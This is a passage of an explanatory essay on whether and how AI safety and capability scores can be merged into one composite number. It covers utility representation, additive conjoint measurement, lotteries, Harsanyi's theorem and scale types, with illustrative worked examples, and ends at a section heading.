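# Combining AI Safety and Capability into a Single Score

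## What does a single score for safety and capability claim?

A composite score combines scores on several criteria into a single number. For an AI model, the criteria usually include a measure of capability, such as the share of hard problems it solves, and a measure of safety, such as how often it refuses to help with a cyberattack. Laboratories, buyers and regulators use composite scores to rank models, train them and decide which to release. The theory behind these scores is older than AI. Decision theory studies when a number can represent a person's preferences, measurement theory studies when it can represent a property of a thing, and social choice theory studies ways to merge several people's rankings into one.

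Suppose a company must pick one of two models for its help desk. Model A scores 90 out of 100 for safety and 70 for capability. Model B scores 80 for safety and 85 for capability. (All numbers in the worked examples are illustrative.) If the company takes a plain average, A gets 80 and B gets 82.5, so it buys B. If it puts a weight of 0.7 on safety and 0.3 on capability, A gets 84 and B gets 81.5, so it buys A. Both models get 82 at a safety weight of 0.6, so the company buys A if the weight is higher and B if it is lower.

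The trade-off rate of a scoring rule is the loss in one criterion that a one-unit gain in another offsets. For a weighted mean with weight w on safety, the rate is w/(1 − w) capability points per safety point. A is ten safety points ahead and fifteen capability points behind, so A wins exactly when the rate is above 1.5, which means w is above 0.6.

Other formulas also set how much capability makes up for a loss of safety, but less visibly. Any formula that ranks model A against model B does this, even if its designer never considered it. If A's safety fell to 80, A would need a capability score of 80 to keep the same composite score under the plain average, 93.3 under the 0.7 weighting, and 78.75 if the rule multiplies the two scores. Model B has 85 for capability, so it beats A under the plain average and the product but loses under the 0.7 weighting. With a safety weight above 0.75, even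 a perfect 100 for capability would not make up for the ten lost points of safety.

Some comparisons don't depend on the trade-off rate between safety and capability. One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Model A dominates a third model with 85 for safety and 65 for capability because A scores higher on both, so any composite score that rises with safety and with capability will rank A above it. A composite score is needed only when neither model dominates the other, and the trade-off rate then determines which one ranks higher.

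Composite scores come in a few common kinds. A benchmark average is the mean, often with equal weights, of a model's results on a set of tests. A safety index combines grades on several safety criteria into one grade for a model or its developer. For a score fitted to pairwise votes, people pick the better of two outputs, and a statistical procedure finds the scores that best predict their choices. The procedure usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one output beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. A reward model is a neural network that learns from similar choices to score any output, and a language model is then trained to produce outputs with high scores.

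Vote-fitted scores and reward models contain a trade-off between safety and capability, even though nobody specifies a safety weight. A voter who picks a useful but slightly risky answer over a cautious refusal accepts less safety for more capability, and the fitted scores reflect that choice.

### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

Decision theorists start with comparisons and add numbers later. Their basic notion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), is weak preference. An agent weakly prefers B to A if she considers B at least as desirable as A. If she also weakly prefers A to B, she is indifferent between them; otherwise, she strictly prefers B.

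The two most important conditions on these comparisons are completeness and transitivity. Completeness requires that, for any two options, she weakly prefers at least one to the other. Transitivity requires that if she weakly prefers B to A and C to B, she also weakly prefers C to A.

Whether completeness is a reasonable demand depends on what "preference" means. Many economists take a preference to be a disposition to choose, in which case completeness is guaranteed, because the company has to buy something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. A safety officer may have no view on whether ten points of safety are worth fifteen points of capability, even if her employer makes her choose one of the models. Many theorists don't consider that irrational, as long as she could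 fill in the missing judgements without breaking transitivity.

Some people doubt transitivity too, and their favourite example fits AI models well. Somebody compares cars A and B mainly on speed, B and C mainly on safety, and A and C mainly on looks. Because a different feature stands out in each pair, they can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The philosopher John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described option should not depend on what it is compared with. The money pump is a more practical defence of transitivity. Suppose an operator finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C. She starts with A, swaps it for B, swaps B for C, and then pays a fee to get A back. Every trade agrees with her preferences, but she ends up with A again, minus the fee.

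A utility function represents an agent's preferences by assigning each option a number, so that the number for B is at least as high as the number for A exactly when the agent weakly prefers B to A. For a finite list of options, a utility function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive.

In the proof, each model's utility is the number of models on the list that it is at least as good as, counting itself. If B is at least as good as A, then by transitivity B is also at least as good as every model that A is at least as good as, so B's count is no lower than A's. If B is strictly better, its count is higher, because it includes B and A's count does not. The counts are therefore a utility function. Conversely, any two numbers can be compared and their order has no cycles, so preferences that follow the numbers can't have gaps or cycles.

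The existence of a score for a leaderboard shows only that the ranking is complete and transitive. Alphabetical order is both, so it has a utility function, and so does a ranking by release date or by the length of the model's name. Ten models have 3,628,800 possible strict rankings, and each one has a utility function. Requiring the score to rise with both safety and capability doesn't help much, because it rules out none of these rankings if no model dominates another.

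Requiring the score to be a weighted mean limits how it can rank models. As the safety weight moves from 0 to 1, each pair of models can change places at most once. Ten models make 45 pairs, so the weighted means of two given sets of scores can produce at most 46 strict rankings. Choosing a weighted mean therefore rules out nearly all possible rankings, and anyone who defends that choice should give a reason for it.

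When there are infinitely many options, completeness and transitivity don't guarantee that a utility function exists. Under the standard theorem, which the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1954, a continuous utility function represents any preferences that are complete, transitive and continuous, provided the set of options is mathematically well behaved. The plane of all safety and capability scores meets this last condition. Continuity means that if an agent strictly prefers model A to model B, she also prefers any model with nearly the same scores as A to any model with nearly the same scores as B. A rule that puts safety first and uses capability only to break ties is not continuous, and no utility function represents it over the whole plane, though one does on any finite list of models, as for every other ranking.

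No leaderboard can test continuity, because every leaderboard is finite. Dean's (2015) lecture notes, *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, give a version of this point from the economist Sydney Afriat, which concerns a finite record of what a shopper bought at various prices. If the record fits the preferences of someone who could always do slightly better with a slightly different basket, it also fits a utility function that is continuous, always rising and concave (extra amounts never add more than earlier ones did). The data therefore give no independent evidence for these properties.

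Debreu's theorem still matters for composite scores for two reasons. First, a formula such as a weighted mean also applies to models that nobody has built yet, so whoever adopts it commits to a ranking of every possible combination of safety and capability. Second, the trade-off rate at a point is a slope, which is only defined if safety and capability can vary continuously.

### Four claims of rising strength

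People who publish a composite score can mean very different things by it, and they rarely specify which.

The most modest reading of a single score is the order claim, that the person whose preferences it represents prefers the model with the higher number. Any numbers in the same order would represent those preferences equally well, so 82 and 80 could become 1,000 and 3. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, puts rankings on leaderboards such as HELM and GLUE, two collections of tests for language models, in this class because they show that one model is better than another but not by how much. Even the order claim can fail. Perrier allows that a single linear scale for capability might not exist, since a model may excel at some tasks and lag at others. If there is no single ranking for capability alone, adding safety is unlikely to make one easier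 to find.

The difference claim goes further and says that the relative sizes of the gaps between scores also have meaning, so a step from 80 to 84 is twice as large as a step from 80 to 82. Numbers with this property are called cardinal, while numbers that give only an order are called ordinal. Averaging utilities over uncertain outcomes requires cardinal utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example of what goes wrong without them. One prospect gives a utility of 2 or 4 with equal chances, for an average of 3. Another gives 0 or 5, for an average of 2.5. If the utilities are only ordinal, the 5 can be changed to a 10, because the order of the outcomes stays the same. The second prospect then averages 5 and ranks above the first, although no preference has changed.

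Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to justify the difference claim using lotteries. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam for a holiday. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two, and we raise the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when that chance is three quarters, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The utilities of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could be 0, 0.75 and 1, or equally 1, 4 and 5, because the two scales differ only in their zero and unit.

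Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is a representation theorem: it proves that preferences meeting certain conditions can be represented by numbers of a certain form. The conditions are completeness, transitivity, a version of continuity for lotteries, and independence, which requires that a component common to two lotteries make no difference to the choice between them. In the early 1950s, Maurice Allais described pairs of lotteries in which many people violate independence, so no expected utility function fits their choices. A benchmark average isn't derived from preferences between lotteries, so anyone who treats the size of the differences between scores as meaningful needs another justification.

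A weighted mean also involves the sum claim, which is that a model's utility equals a contribution from its safety plus a contribution from its capability, and that neither contribution depends on the other score. Someone who thinks a given lapse is worse in a model that can write working malware has a reason to doubt this. Debreu gave conditions for sums as well, in 1960. One is preferential independence, which means that the preference between levels of one criterion does not depend on the fixed levels of the others.

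The most ambitious reading is the magnitude claim, which says that the composite measures a quantity that existed before anyone calculated it, as a thermometer measures temperature. People assume this when they talk about how safe a model "really is", or treat its overall quality as a fact that different tests estimate with more or less error. The existence theorems don't support this claim, because they start from preferences and derive a number that fits them.

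### Whose utility?

A utility function represents an agent's preferences, so anyone who offers a composite score as a utility needs to specify whose preferences it represents. For models A and B, suppose a user would give up half a capability point for one more safety point, a developer would give up one, and a regulator would give up four. Written as weighted means, the user's score puts B ahead by 83.3 to 76.7, and the developer's puts B ahead by 82.5 to 80. The regulator's score puts A ahead by 86 to 81. All three agree on every measurement and none has made a mistake, so the rankings differ only because the three value safety differently relative to capability.

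If the score is meant to express the utility of society, someone has to construct society's preferences from those of its members. Two methods that both treat the three parties equally can lead to different winners. Averaging the three trade-off rates gives about 1.83 capability points per safety point, which is above 1.5, so A wins. Averaging the three safety weights gives about 0.54, which is below 0.6, so B wins.

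People's preferences alone give no basis for adding their utilities together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who have the same preferences over three holidays and over lotteries between them. One may love the idea of visiting Cardiff, while the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives, so their preferences don't show which of them gains more from the trip. In the same way, a developer and a regulator could agree on every comparison of models, including risky ones, and still give no basis for adding the developer's utility to the regulator's. An analyst can rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then add them, but only by assuming that the step from worst to best matters equally to everyone.

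In practice, whoever happens to be involved in producing a score usually sets its trade-off between safety and capability. For a benchmark average, that is the people who chose the tests and the weights. If they used equal weights by default, they set a rate of one point of safety for one point of capability, probably without anyone having argued for it. For a score fitted to votes, it is the voters, and for a reward model, it is the raters, who typically follow the developer's guidelines. Votes are an especially doubtful basis for deciding how much safety should count, because a user who votes for the more obliging answer benefits from it, while a stranger may be harmed when somebody else asks the same model for help with a fraud.

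### Describing choices and measuring a magnitude

If the company settles on an owner, looks back over years of its own purchases, and finds a formula that fits them all, it has shown that it chose as if it were maximising that number. This is a real finding, because the purchases might not have fitted any such formula. In Dean's simplest example of failure, someone picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No complete and transitive preference produces those choices unless it allows ties, and one that allows unlimited ties fits any choices, since a person indifferent between all the options can pick anything. For this reason Dean treats the inference from choice to preference as part of a model that needs testing. A customer who leaves a large wine shop with a bottle, for example, probably stopped looking before she found her favourite wine there.

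A successful fit does not settle what the score represents. *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Okasha, 2015) contrasts a mentalistic reading, on which utilities are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent the agent's preferences. Philosophers typically hold the mentalistic view and economists the behaviouristic one. Okasha argues that the mentalistic reading is better for describing people, but that using decision theory to advise them requires the behaviouristic one.

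The behaviouristic reading makes the weaker claim for a composite score. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a book review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, sets out the usual objection that if utility only measures preference, and choice reveals preference, then utility cannot explain why the agent chose as she did or restrict what she does in a new situation. The second limit matters most for AI models, because a developer wants a score for next month's release. Suppose the company's past purchases show only that it values a safety point at somewhere between one and two capability points. Formulas with rates of one and two both fit that record, but the first gives B the higher score and the second gives it to A.

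More data would narrow the rate, but some ambiguities would remain even with a complete record. Multiplying each model's two scores gives A 6,300 and B 6,800. Adding the logarithms of the scores gives about 3.80 and 3.83. The two procedures rank every pair of models the same way, so no choice could reveal whether safety and capability "really" multiply or add. The draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* works through the parallel problem for degrees of belief. It replaces each probability p with 10 to the power p, changes the rule for combining beliefs and utilities from adding to multiplying, and recovers exactly the same preferences. On the view the paper defends, this is the same psychology in a different notation. Other substitutions in the paper, including one that distorts the probabilities and corrects for it with an attitude to risk, also preserve every preference.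 On that view, however, they describe a different mind, and preferences alone cannot settle which description is true.

One argument for treating utilities as real magnitudes appeals to inference to the best explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concedes that the utilities derived from a theorem need not be the agent's actual desires, but suggests that this kind of inference favours taking them that way. If someone's choices fit together as though she had certain beliefs and desires, the most likely reason is that she has them. The argument is fairly good for a person but much weaker for a composite score, where the numbers fit together because an analyst put them through a formula.

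For AI, the case for a magnitude has to come from the measurements themselves. Perrier distinguishes the raw score on a benchmark from the underlying trait that an evaluator infers from it using a statistical model. That inference can be especially unreliable for safety. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, ran a pilot with test items in which a model must work out which piece of text counts as an instruction. Of 54 outputs, 36 fully succeeded at the task and 46 complied with the policy, so a single pass rate would be 67% or 85% depending on whether "pass" means task success or policy compliance. A language model that graded the same outputs matched Reynolds's labels between 66.7% and 98.1% of the time, depending on the type of label, but it matched none of the labels on the outputs that Reynolds had marked as risky. Because the pilot is tiny and the reference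 labels are one person's, Reynolds refuses to draw a vendor ranking or a universal safety score from it, and holds that each of those uses would need its own evidence.

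## When can safety and capability be added together?

Under the sum claim, a model's utility is a safety contribution plus a capability contribution, which need not be the raw scores. A buyer's preferences have an additive representation if there is a function v of the safety score and a function w of the capability score such that she considers one model at least as good as another exactly when its total, v + w, is at least as high. A weighted mean is the special case where v and w are linear, so a point of safety is worth the same number of capability points everywhere on the scale.

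A formula can fit this description without containing a plus sign. A product of scores, for example, can be rewritten as a sum of logarithms. Luce and Narens (1983) describe the same choice in classical physics, where products are the convention but sums of logarithms would work equally well. The F-measure, a harmonic mean of two scores, also becomes a sum if each score is replaced by its negative reciprocal. The important question is which preferences a sum can fit, however the formula is written.

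In the first half of the twentieth century, several physicists doubted that psychologists could measure anything in this way. Norman Campbell argued that measurement needs an operation that joins two objects into one, such as laying two rods end to end (Luce and Suppes, *Representational Measurement Theory*). There is no way to join two chatbots into one that is twice as safe. Additive conjoint measurement avoids the need for such an operation by using each criterion to measure the other. Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* developed it for economists in 1960. R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey independently found an algebraic version in 1964, and Luce, David Krantz, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky gave the standard treatment in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971).

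### Five conditions for a sum

The buyer's preferences must first be complete and transitive, which measurement theorists call a weak order. She must be able to rank any two models, even a cautious one that solves few problems against a reckless one that solves many.

Preferential independence requires that if someone prefers a capability of 85 to one of 70 when both models score 80 for safety, they also prefer it when both score 95 or 40. Likewise, their preferences between safety scores must not depend on the capability the models share. Luce and Suppes test this graphically by plotting a model's value against its safety, with a separate curve for each level of capability. If the curves cross, independence fails.

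Many rankings satisfy independence and still fit no sum. Suppose a buyer ranks nine models from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), one for each combination of three safety scores and three capability scores:

| | Capability 70 | Capability 80 | Capability 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety 70** | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| **Safety 80** | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| **Safety 90** | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The ranks rise along every row and down every column, so independence holds. Each model can be written as a pair (safety, capability). The buyer prefers (80, 70) to (70, 80), so raising safety from 70 to 80 must contribute more than raising capability from 70 to 80. She also prefers (90, 80) to (80, 90), so raising safety from 80 to 90 must contribute more than raising capability from 80 to 90. Together, these imply that raising safety from 70 to 90 contributes more than raising capability from 70 to 90. But she prefers (70, 90) to (90,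 70), so no choice of v and w fits her ranking. She may have a good reason for this preference, for example that a model with a capability of 70 can't do the job however safe it is.

Double cancellation rules out this pattern. If (80, 70) is at least as good as (70, 80), and (90, 80) is at least as good as (80, 90), then (90, 70) must be at least as good as (70, 90). The condition is called double cancellation because, when the two inequalities are added, the contributions of the two middle levels appear on both sides and cancel. Luce and Suppes use a version for ties only, the Thomsen condition. It is named after G. Thomsen, who first proved the result about three families of parallel lines that Debreu's paper relies on. If the buyer swaps ranks 4 and 5, a sum does fit, with contributions of 0, 8 and 13 for the three safety levels and 0, 6 and 10 for the three capability levels.

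A table with five levels of each criterion contains 100 three-by-three tables, any of which can fail the test. A large table can pass all these tests and still not fit any sum, because longer chains of comparisons can conflict. With a finite table, it is easier to write every comparison as an inequality between unknown contributions and have a computer look for a solution. In 1979, Perline, Wright and Wainer found considerable violations of the cancellation conditions in answers to a parole questionnaire, though not in intelligence-test results from Danish troops.

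Solvability requires that the buyer can always make two models equally good by adjusting one criterion. Suppose a model with a capability of 70 is worse than another model when its safety is 80 and better when its safety is 99. Some safety score in between must make the two equally good. Letter grades for safety violate this condition, because there may be nothing between a B and an A. Christophe Gonzales notes that the standard theories, which require solvability for every criterion, exclude applications with discrete variables for this reason. A rule that uses capability only to break ties in safety also violates the condition, since two models with different safety scores never tie.

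Debreu assumed continuity where Luce and Tukey assumed solvability, but the two assumptions are closely related. According to *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* (2022), a continuous weak order on a space like the plane of scores always satisfies a restricted form of solvability, which can replace continuity if higher scores are never worse. In *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, Wakker (1988) generalises Debreu's theorem but argues that the algebraic approach is preferable.

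The Archimedean condition requires that enough steps of equal value on one criterion eventually pass any given level. It can fail if a buyer prefers any model that scores 95 for safety to every model that scores lower, whatever their capabilities, and steps of equal value keep getting shorter as safety approaches 95. An endless series of steps might then never reach 95, and no finite number could express how much better a 95 is. Like continuity, this condition cannot be tested on a finite leaderboard.

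### How the two scales are built, and how far they are unique

When the conditions hold, a buyer can construct v and w by asking which models it considers equally good. Bouyssou and Pirlot set out the procedure in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* (multiple criteria decision making). Suppose the buyer starts from a model at (80, 70) and takes the capability step from 70 to 75 as its unit. It asks how safe a model with a capability of 70 would have to be to match one at (80, 75). If the answer is 84, the safety step from 80 to 84 is also worth one unit. Keeping capability at 70, the buyer then decides that a safety score of 87 would match (84, 75), and 89 would match (87, 75). The safety scores 80, 84, 87 and 89 therefore have values of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

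Measurement theorists call such a series a standard sequence. It works like the marks on a ruler, but these marks are four, three and two points apart. A sum may fit this company's preferences, but a weighted mean of the raw scores doesn't, because a point of safety is worth twice as much just below 89 as just above 80.

Capability gets its scale in the same way, with the safety step from 80 to 84 as the unit. If a model with 80 for safety needs a capability of 82 to match (84, 75), then capabilities of 70, 75 and 82 have values of 0, 1 and 2. Models at (87, 75) and (84, 82), which the company has not yet compared, then both have a total of 3, so the company should be indifferent between them, as the Thomsen condition requires. If the company prefers one of them, no sum fits its answers.

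According to Luce and Suppes, an analyst may multiply the resulting scales, v and w, by the same positive number and add a different constant to each, but may not change them in any other way. The analyst can therefore choose each scale's zero separately, but can't stretch one scale without stretching the other. If going from 80 to 84 in safety is worth as much as going from 70 to 75 in capability, that stays true under every permitted change. But moving one of the zeros can reverse a claim that safety contributes more than capability to a model's score. When people say that safety makes up 60% of a score, they are usually describing the ranges that someone chose for the two scales.

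The scales are unique only if the score has to be a sum, because a product can give the same ranking. Preferences between known models therefore can't justify averaging v + w over uncertain outcomes.

Finite tables allow even more freedom in choosing the scales. In the repaired nine-model table, contributions of 0, 14 and 25 for safety and 0, 12 and 22 for capability give exactly the same ranking as the first set. The step from 70 to 80 in safety is 1.6 times the step from 80 to 90 on the first set and about 1.3 times on the second, so no change of zero or unit turns one into the other. This freedom can affect predictions. In Bouyssou and Pirlot's example with five rods, two ways of assigning lengths agree with every comparison made, but for a pair of combined rods that nobody has compared, one predicts a tie and the other a difference. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* studies when finite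 sets of levels are enough to make additive scales unique.

With three or more criteria, a sum can be easier to justify. If all the criteria matter and solvability holds, double cancellation needs no separate test because it follows from a stronger form of independence, which covers groups of criteria as well as single ones. If the third criterion is cost, for example, the trade-off between safety and capability must not depend on the price. Bouyssou and Pirlot warn that independence for each single criterion does not guarantee this, and Gonzales gives a counterexample showing that double cancellation need not follow from the stronger form when only two of the criteria are solvable.

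### When more capability makes a model worse

Preferential independence is the condition that safety and capability are most likely to violate. Bouyssou and Pirlot say that their field almost universally accepts this condition, at least in its weaker form, but that counterexamples are easy to find. For example, most gourmets want red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so their preferred wine depends on the main course.

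For an AI model, the difficulty is that capability can increase harm as well as benefit. Let c be the share of attempted tasks that a model completes and s the share of its behaviour that is safe. Each completed task brings a benefit b, and each unsafe one also causes a loss L. The utility per attempted task is then

u = c(b − L(1 − s)).

With b = 1 and L = 20, an unsafe task subtracts twenty times as much as a completed task adds, and the formula becomes u = c(20s − 19). u is therefore zero when s is 0.95.

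| | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **s = 0.99** | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| **s = 0.95** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **s = 0.90** | −0.10 | −0.50 | −1.00 |

More capability helps when s is 0.99, makes no difference at 0.95 and hurts at 0.90. In an additive representation, w(1) would have to be higher than w(0.1) to fit the case where s is 0.99, and lower to fit the case where s is 0.90. No functions v and w, even nonlinear ones, can do both.

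This also undermines Pareto dominance, which seemed to need no trade-off rate. If two models have s = 0.90, one with c = 1 dominates one with c = 0.1 because it is equally safe and more capable. But its utility is lower, at −1 compared with −0.1. Dominance settles a comparison only if more of each criterion is always at least as good, and here more capability is worse. Every composite score that rises with both safety and capability therefore ranks these two models in the wrong order.

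More flexible formulas don't necessarily help. A Choquet integral of two criteria is in effect a weighted mean whose weights depend on whether safety or capability has the lower score. *Axiomatization of the Choquet integral for 2-dimensional heterogeneous product sets* (2015) derives the integral from conditions that include a weak kind of separability, which forbids only the reversal of a strict preference. The example contains such a reversal, so a Choquet integral can't represent it either.

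If the company considers only models with s above 0.95, it can use a sum. There u is positive, and log c + log(20s − 19) ranks models in the same order as u. Unlike a weighted mean of the raw scores, this sum doesn't trade safety against capability at a fixed rate. A model with c = 0.5 and s = 0.99 and a model with c = 1 and s = 0.97 both have a utility of 0.4, but at the margin, one percentage point of safety is worth 12.5 percentage points of capability for the first and 50 for the second. Below 0.95 a different sum fits, in which capability counts against the model. The first sum is undefined when s is 0.95 or lower, so anyone using it needs to know beforehand whether a model's s is above 0.95.

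According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, many decision analysts blame failures of independence in such examples on a poor choice of criteria. That explanation works rather well here. Expected benefit is c and expected harm is 20c(1 − s), so u is the benefit minus the harm, which is a sum. But a safety benchmark measures 1 − s, and converting that into harm requires knowing how much the model gets done and how bad each lapse is. Adding the benchmark scores skips this conversion.

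The example also assumes that harm grows in proportion to capability. If a lapse does the same damage whatever the model's capability, utility is c − 20(1 − s), a weighted sum of the two raw scores with a rate of 20. This assumption of equal damage may be about right for rude replies, but it is much less plausible for help with a cyberattack, because a model that can't write working code does little damage even if it always agrees to try. Whether the scores can be added therefore depends partly on which harms the safety score covers.

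### Adding scores when the outcome is uncertain

A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't know exactly how capable and safe it will be in use, so she is choosing between lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers such choices. Its continuity condition requires that if she prefers P to Q and Q to R, some lottery between P and R is exactly as good as Q. She violates this condition if she would refuse any chance of a catastrophe, however small, no matter how much capability she gained. The independence condition requires that her preference between two lotteries not depend on any component they share.

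This independence condition differs from preferential independence and is easier to defend. If a lottery yields either P or R, but never both, it is not obvious how R could make P better or worse. But a model's safety and capability always occur together, and each can change what the other is worth.

If the conditions hold, the developer ranks lotteries by their average utility u. Luce and Suppes stress that this averaging is quite different from adding lengths. The theorem doesn't require u to be a sum of contributions from safety and capability.

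Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) is the classic account of when u is such a sum. It requires additive independence, which means that preferences between lotteries depend only on the probabilities of each safety level and of each capability level, not on how the levels are paired. The test compares a lottery with equal chances of a model that is high on both criteria and a model that is low on both with a lottery that gives equal chances of a model that is high only on safety and a model that is high only on capability. Each level has the same probability in both lotteries, so if u is a sum, both lotteries have the same average utility. Conversely, if the developer is indifferent between the two lotteries for every choice of levels, her utility function is a sum.

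The formula from the previous example is not additive, as we can see when c is 1 or 0.1 and s is 0.99 or 0.90. An even lottery that pairs high c with high s and low c with low s gives utilities of 0.80 and −0.10, for an average of 0.35. An even lottery that pairs high c with low s and low c with high s gives −1.00 and 0.08, for an average of −0.46. Additivity requires the two averages to be equal. They differ because only the second lottery can produce a highly capable model that is unsafe.

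The test can fail even when more capability always helps. With s = 0.99 or 0.96, the matched pairing averages 0.41 and the crossed pairing 0.14. The sum of logarithms ranks all four of these models correctly, but it gives the two lotteries the same average. A developer could safely use it to choose between models with known scores, but averaging it over models with unknown scores could lead her to a bad decision.

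Keeney and Raiffa's other main form allows for an interaction. It needs only utility independence, which means that preferences between lotteries over capability do not depend on the fixed level of safety, and the same with the criteria exchanged. If u and the separate utilities u_s and u_c all run from 0 to 1, then

u = k_s u_s + k_c u_c + (1 − k_s − k_c) u_s u_c.

When the last coefficient is zero, this is the additive form. Otherwise, decision analysts call it multiplicative, because shifting and rescaling turns it into a product. If the coefficient is positive, each criterion is worth more when the other is high.

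For c between 0.1 and 1 and s between 0.96 and 0.99, the example gives k_s = 0.08, k_c = 0.23 and an interaction of 0.69. Over two thirds of the difference in utility between the worst and best models therefore comes from having safety and capability together. A developer can find k_c by considering a lottery between the best and worst models, and finding the chance of the best model at which she would be indifferent between the lottery and a model with the highest capability and the lowest safety. In this example, that chance is 23%. If she includes models with s below 0.95, utility independence fails as well, because her preferences between lotteries over capability reverse.

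### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

The best general argument for a weighted sum is a theorem about society that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that society's preferences satisfy them too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is, a condition known as Pareto indifference. It concludes that society's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. If society must also prefer whatever someone prefers and nobody opposes, the weights can all be positive.

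The proof starts from Pareto indifference, which implies that society's expected utility depends only on individuals' expected utilities. If society has an equal chance of facing either of two lotteries, each individual's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two lotteries, and so is society's. Other probabilities give weighted averages in the same way. A function that preserves these averages must be a weighted sum plus a constant, so we don't need to assume that utilities add up across people.

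Critics have challenged each premise. Allais's examples suggest that real people don't always follow the first. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities are given and that everyone agrees on them. If a developer thinks there is a 1% chance of misuse and a regulator thinks it is 10%, they are in effect evaluating different lotteries.

The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise, independence, in 1967. Suppose a release must expose one of two equally deserving groups to a risk, and society is indifferent about which. Independence implies that society is also indifferent between picking the first group and tossing a coin, although the coin gives both groups a fair chance. Harsanyi's defenders can answer that fairness is part of the outcome, so "exposed after a fair toss" differs from "exposed because somebody picked them". This preserves the premise, but outcomes must then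 include more detail than any list of scores contains.

Pareto indifference is hard to reject when people have the same beliefs, but the case for it is weaker when they agree for incompatible reasons. A developer may be indifferent between releasing a model and holding it back because she expects neither sales nor attacks, while a regulator is indifferent because he expects a lot of both. Their shared indifference is poor evidence that the decision doesn't matter, since at least one of them is wrong about the facts.

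Even when all three premises hold, Harsanyi's theorem adds people's utilities, not criteria such as safety and capability. Suppose a user and a regulator both evaluate models with u = c(1 − L(1 − s)), but L is 5 for the user and 35 for the regulator. The user wants more capability whenever s is above 0.80, and the regulator only when s is above about 0.97. With equal weights, the sum of their utilities is proportional to c(1 − 20(1 − s)), which is the formula from the example. No sum of separate contributions from safety and capability can represent this score, even though it is a sum of the two people's utilities.

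The theorem's Pareto indifference premise fails if we replace the people with criteria, imagining one judge who cares only about safety and another who cares only about capability. The premise would require the composite to be indifferent between any two lotteries that both judges find equally good. The matched and crossed lotteries are such a pair, since each judge sees the same probabilities in both, so the premise fails for the same reason as additive independence. Pareto indifference is more plausible for real people, who can reasonably expect society to go along with them when they agree, than for imaginary judges who each ignore half of what matters.

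Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, objected to Harsanyi's claim that the theorem supports utilitarianism, the view that society should maximise total welfare. Nothing in the premises makes von Neumann–Morgenstern utility a measure of welfare. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of her welfare. Model X gives a user and a bystander a welfare of 0.49 each, and model Y gives the user 1 and the bystander 0.04. Total welfare is higher for Y (1.04 against 0.98), but total utility is higher for X (1.4 against 1.2), so X ranks higher under the theorem with equal weights.

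Harsanyi replied that the risks people will take for something show how much they want it, so their utilities carry information about welfare. Critics answer that willingness to take risks also reflects a person's attitude to gambling. John Broome and Hilary Greaves have defended Harsanyi differently. They doubt that "twice as much welfare" had a precise meaning before anyone used lotteries to define it. If it had none, choosing the scale on which expected utility works is a reasonable way to give it one, and the theorem does not leave out a separate quantity of welfare.

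This last reply seems sufficient for someone who only wants to rank releases. If she accepts the premises, the weighted sum of utilities ranks the releases correctly whether or not those utilities measure welfare. Sen and Weymark's objection still applies to the claim that the sum measures an amount of good, because the sum could guide every decision correctly without measuring that. The theorem also doesn't give the weights a meaning independent of the utility scales, because doubling one person's utility scale and halving her weight leaves the ranking unchanged.

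## Which calculations do the scales of the scores allow?

A weight on capability, like the weights in Harsanyi's theorem, has meaning only relative to the unit of the score it multiplies. If an analyst halves every capability score but keeps the same weight, the ranking can change even though the models are the same. Anyone who averages two scores therefore needs to know which features of the numbers come from the models and which come from the choice of unit or zero.

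In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which changes to their numbers lose no information. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021) explain his four types in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*. Each type also allows the summaries of the types above it.

| Scale type | Permitted changes | Example | Summary it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nominal** | Any relabelling that keeps different things different | Country of birth | Most common value |
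| **Ordinal** | Any change that keeps the order | Sweetness grades of wine | Median |
| **Interval** | A new unit and a new zero | Temperature in Celsius | Arithmetic mean |
| **Ratio** | A new unit | Length | Geometric mean |

Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, adds absolute measurements, such as a person's number of children, which don't need a unit.

A statement about scores is meaningful, in the technical sense, if no permitted change of the numbers alters whether it is true. "A mouse weighs more than an elephant" is meaningful because it is false in both kilograms and pounds. Comparisons of averages on an ordinal scale are not meaningful, as with the two prospects whose averages switched order when a utility of 5 became 10. Comparisons of medians are, because a change that preserves the order leaves the same item in the middle.

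### Changing the unit and the zero

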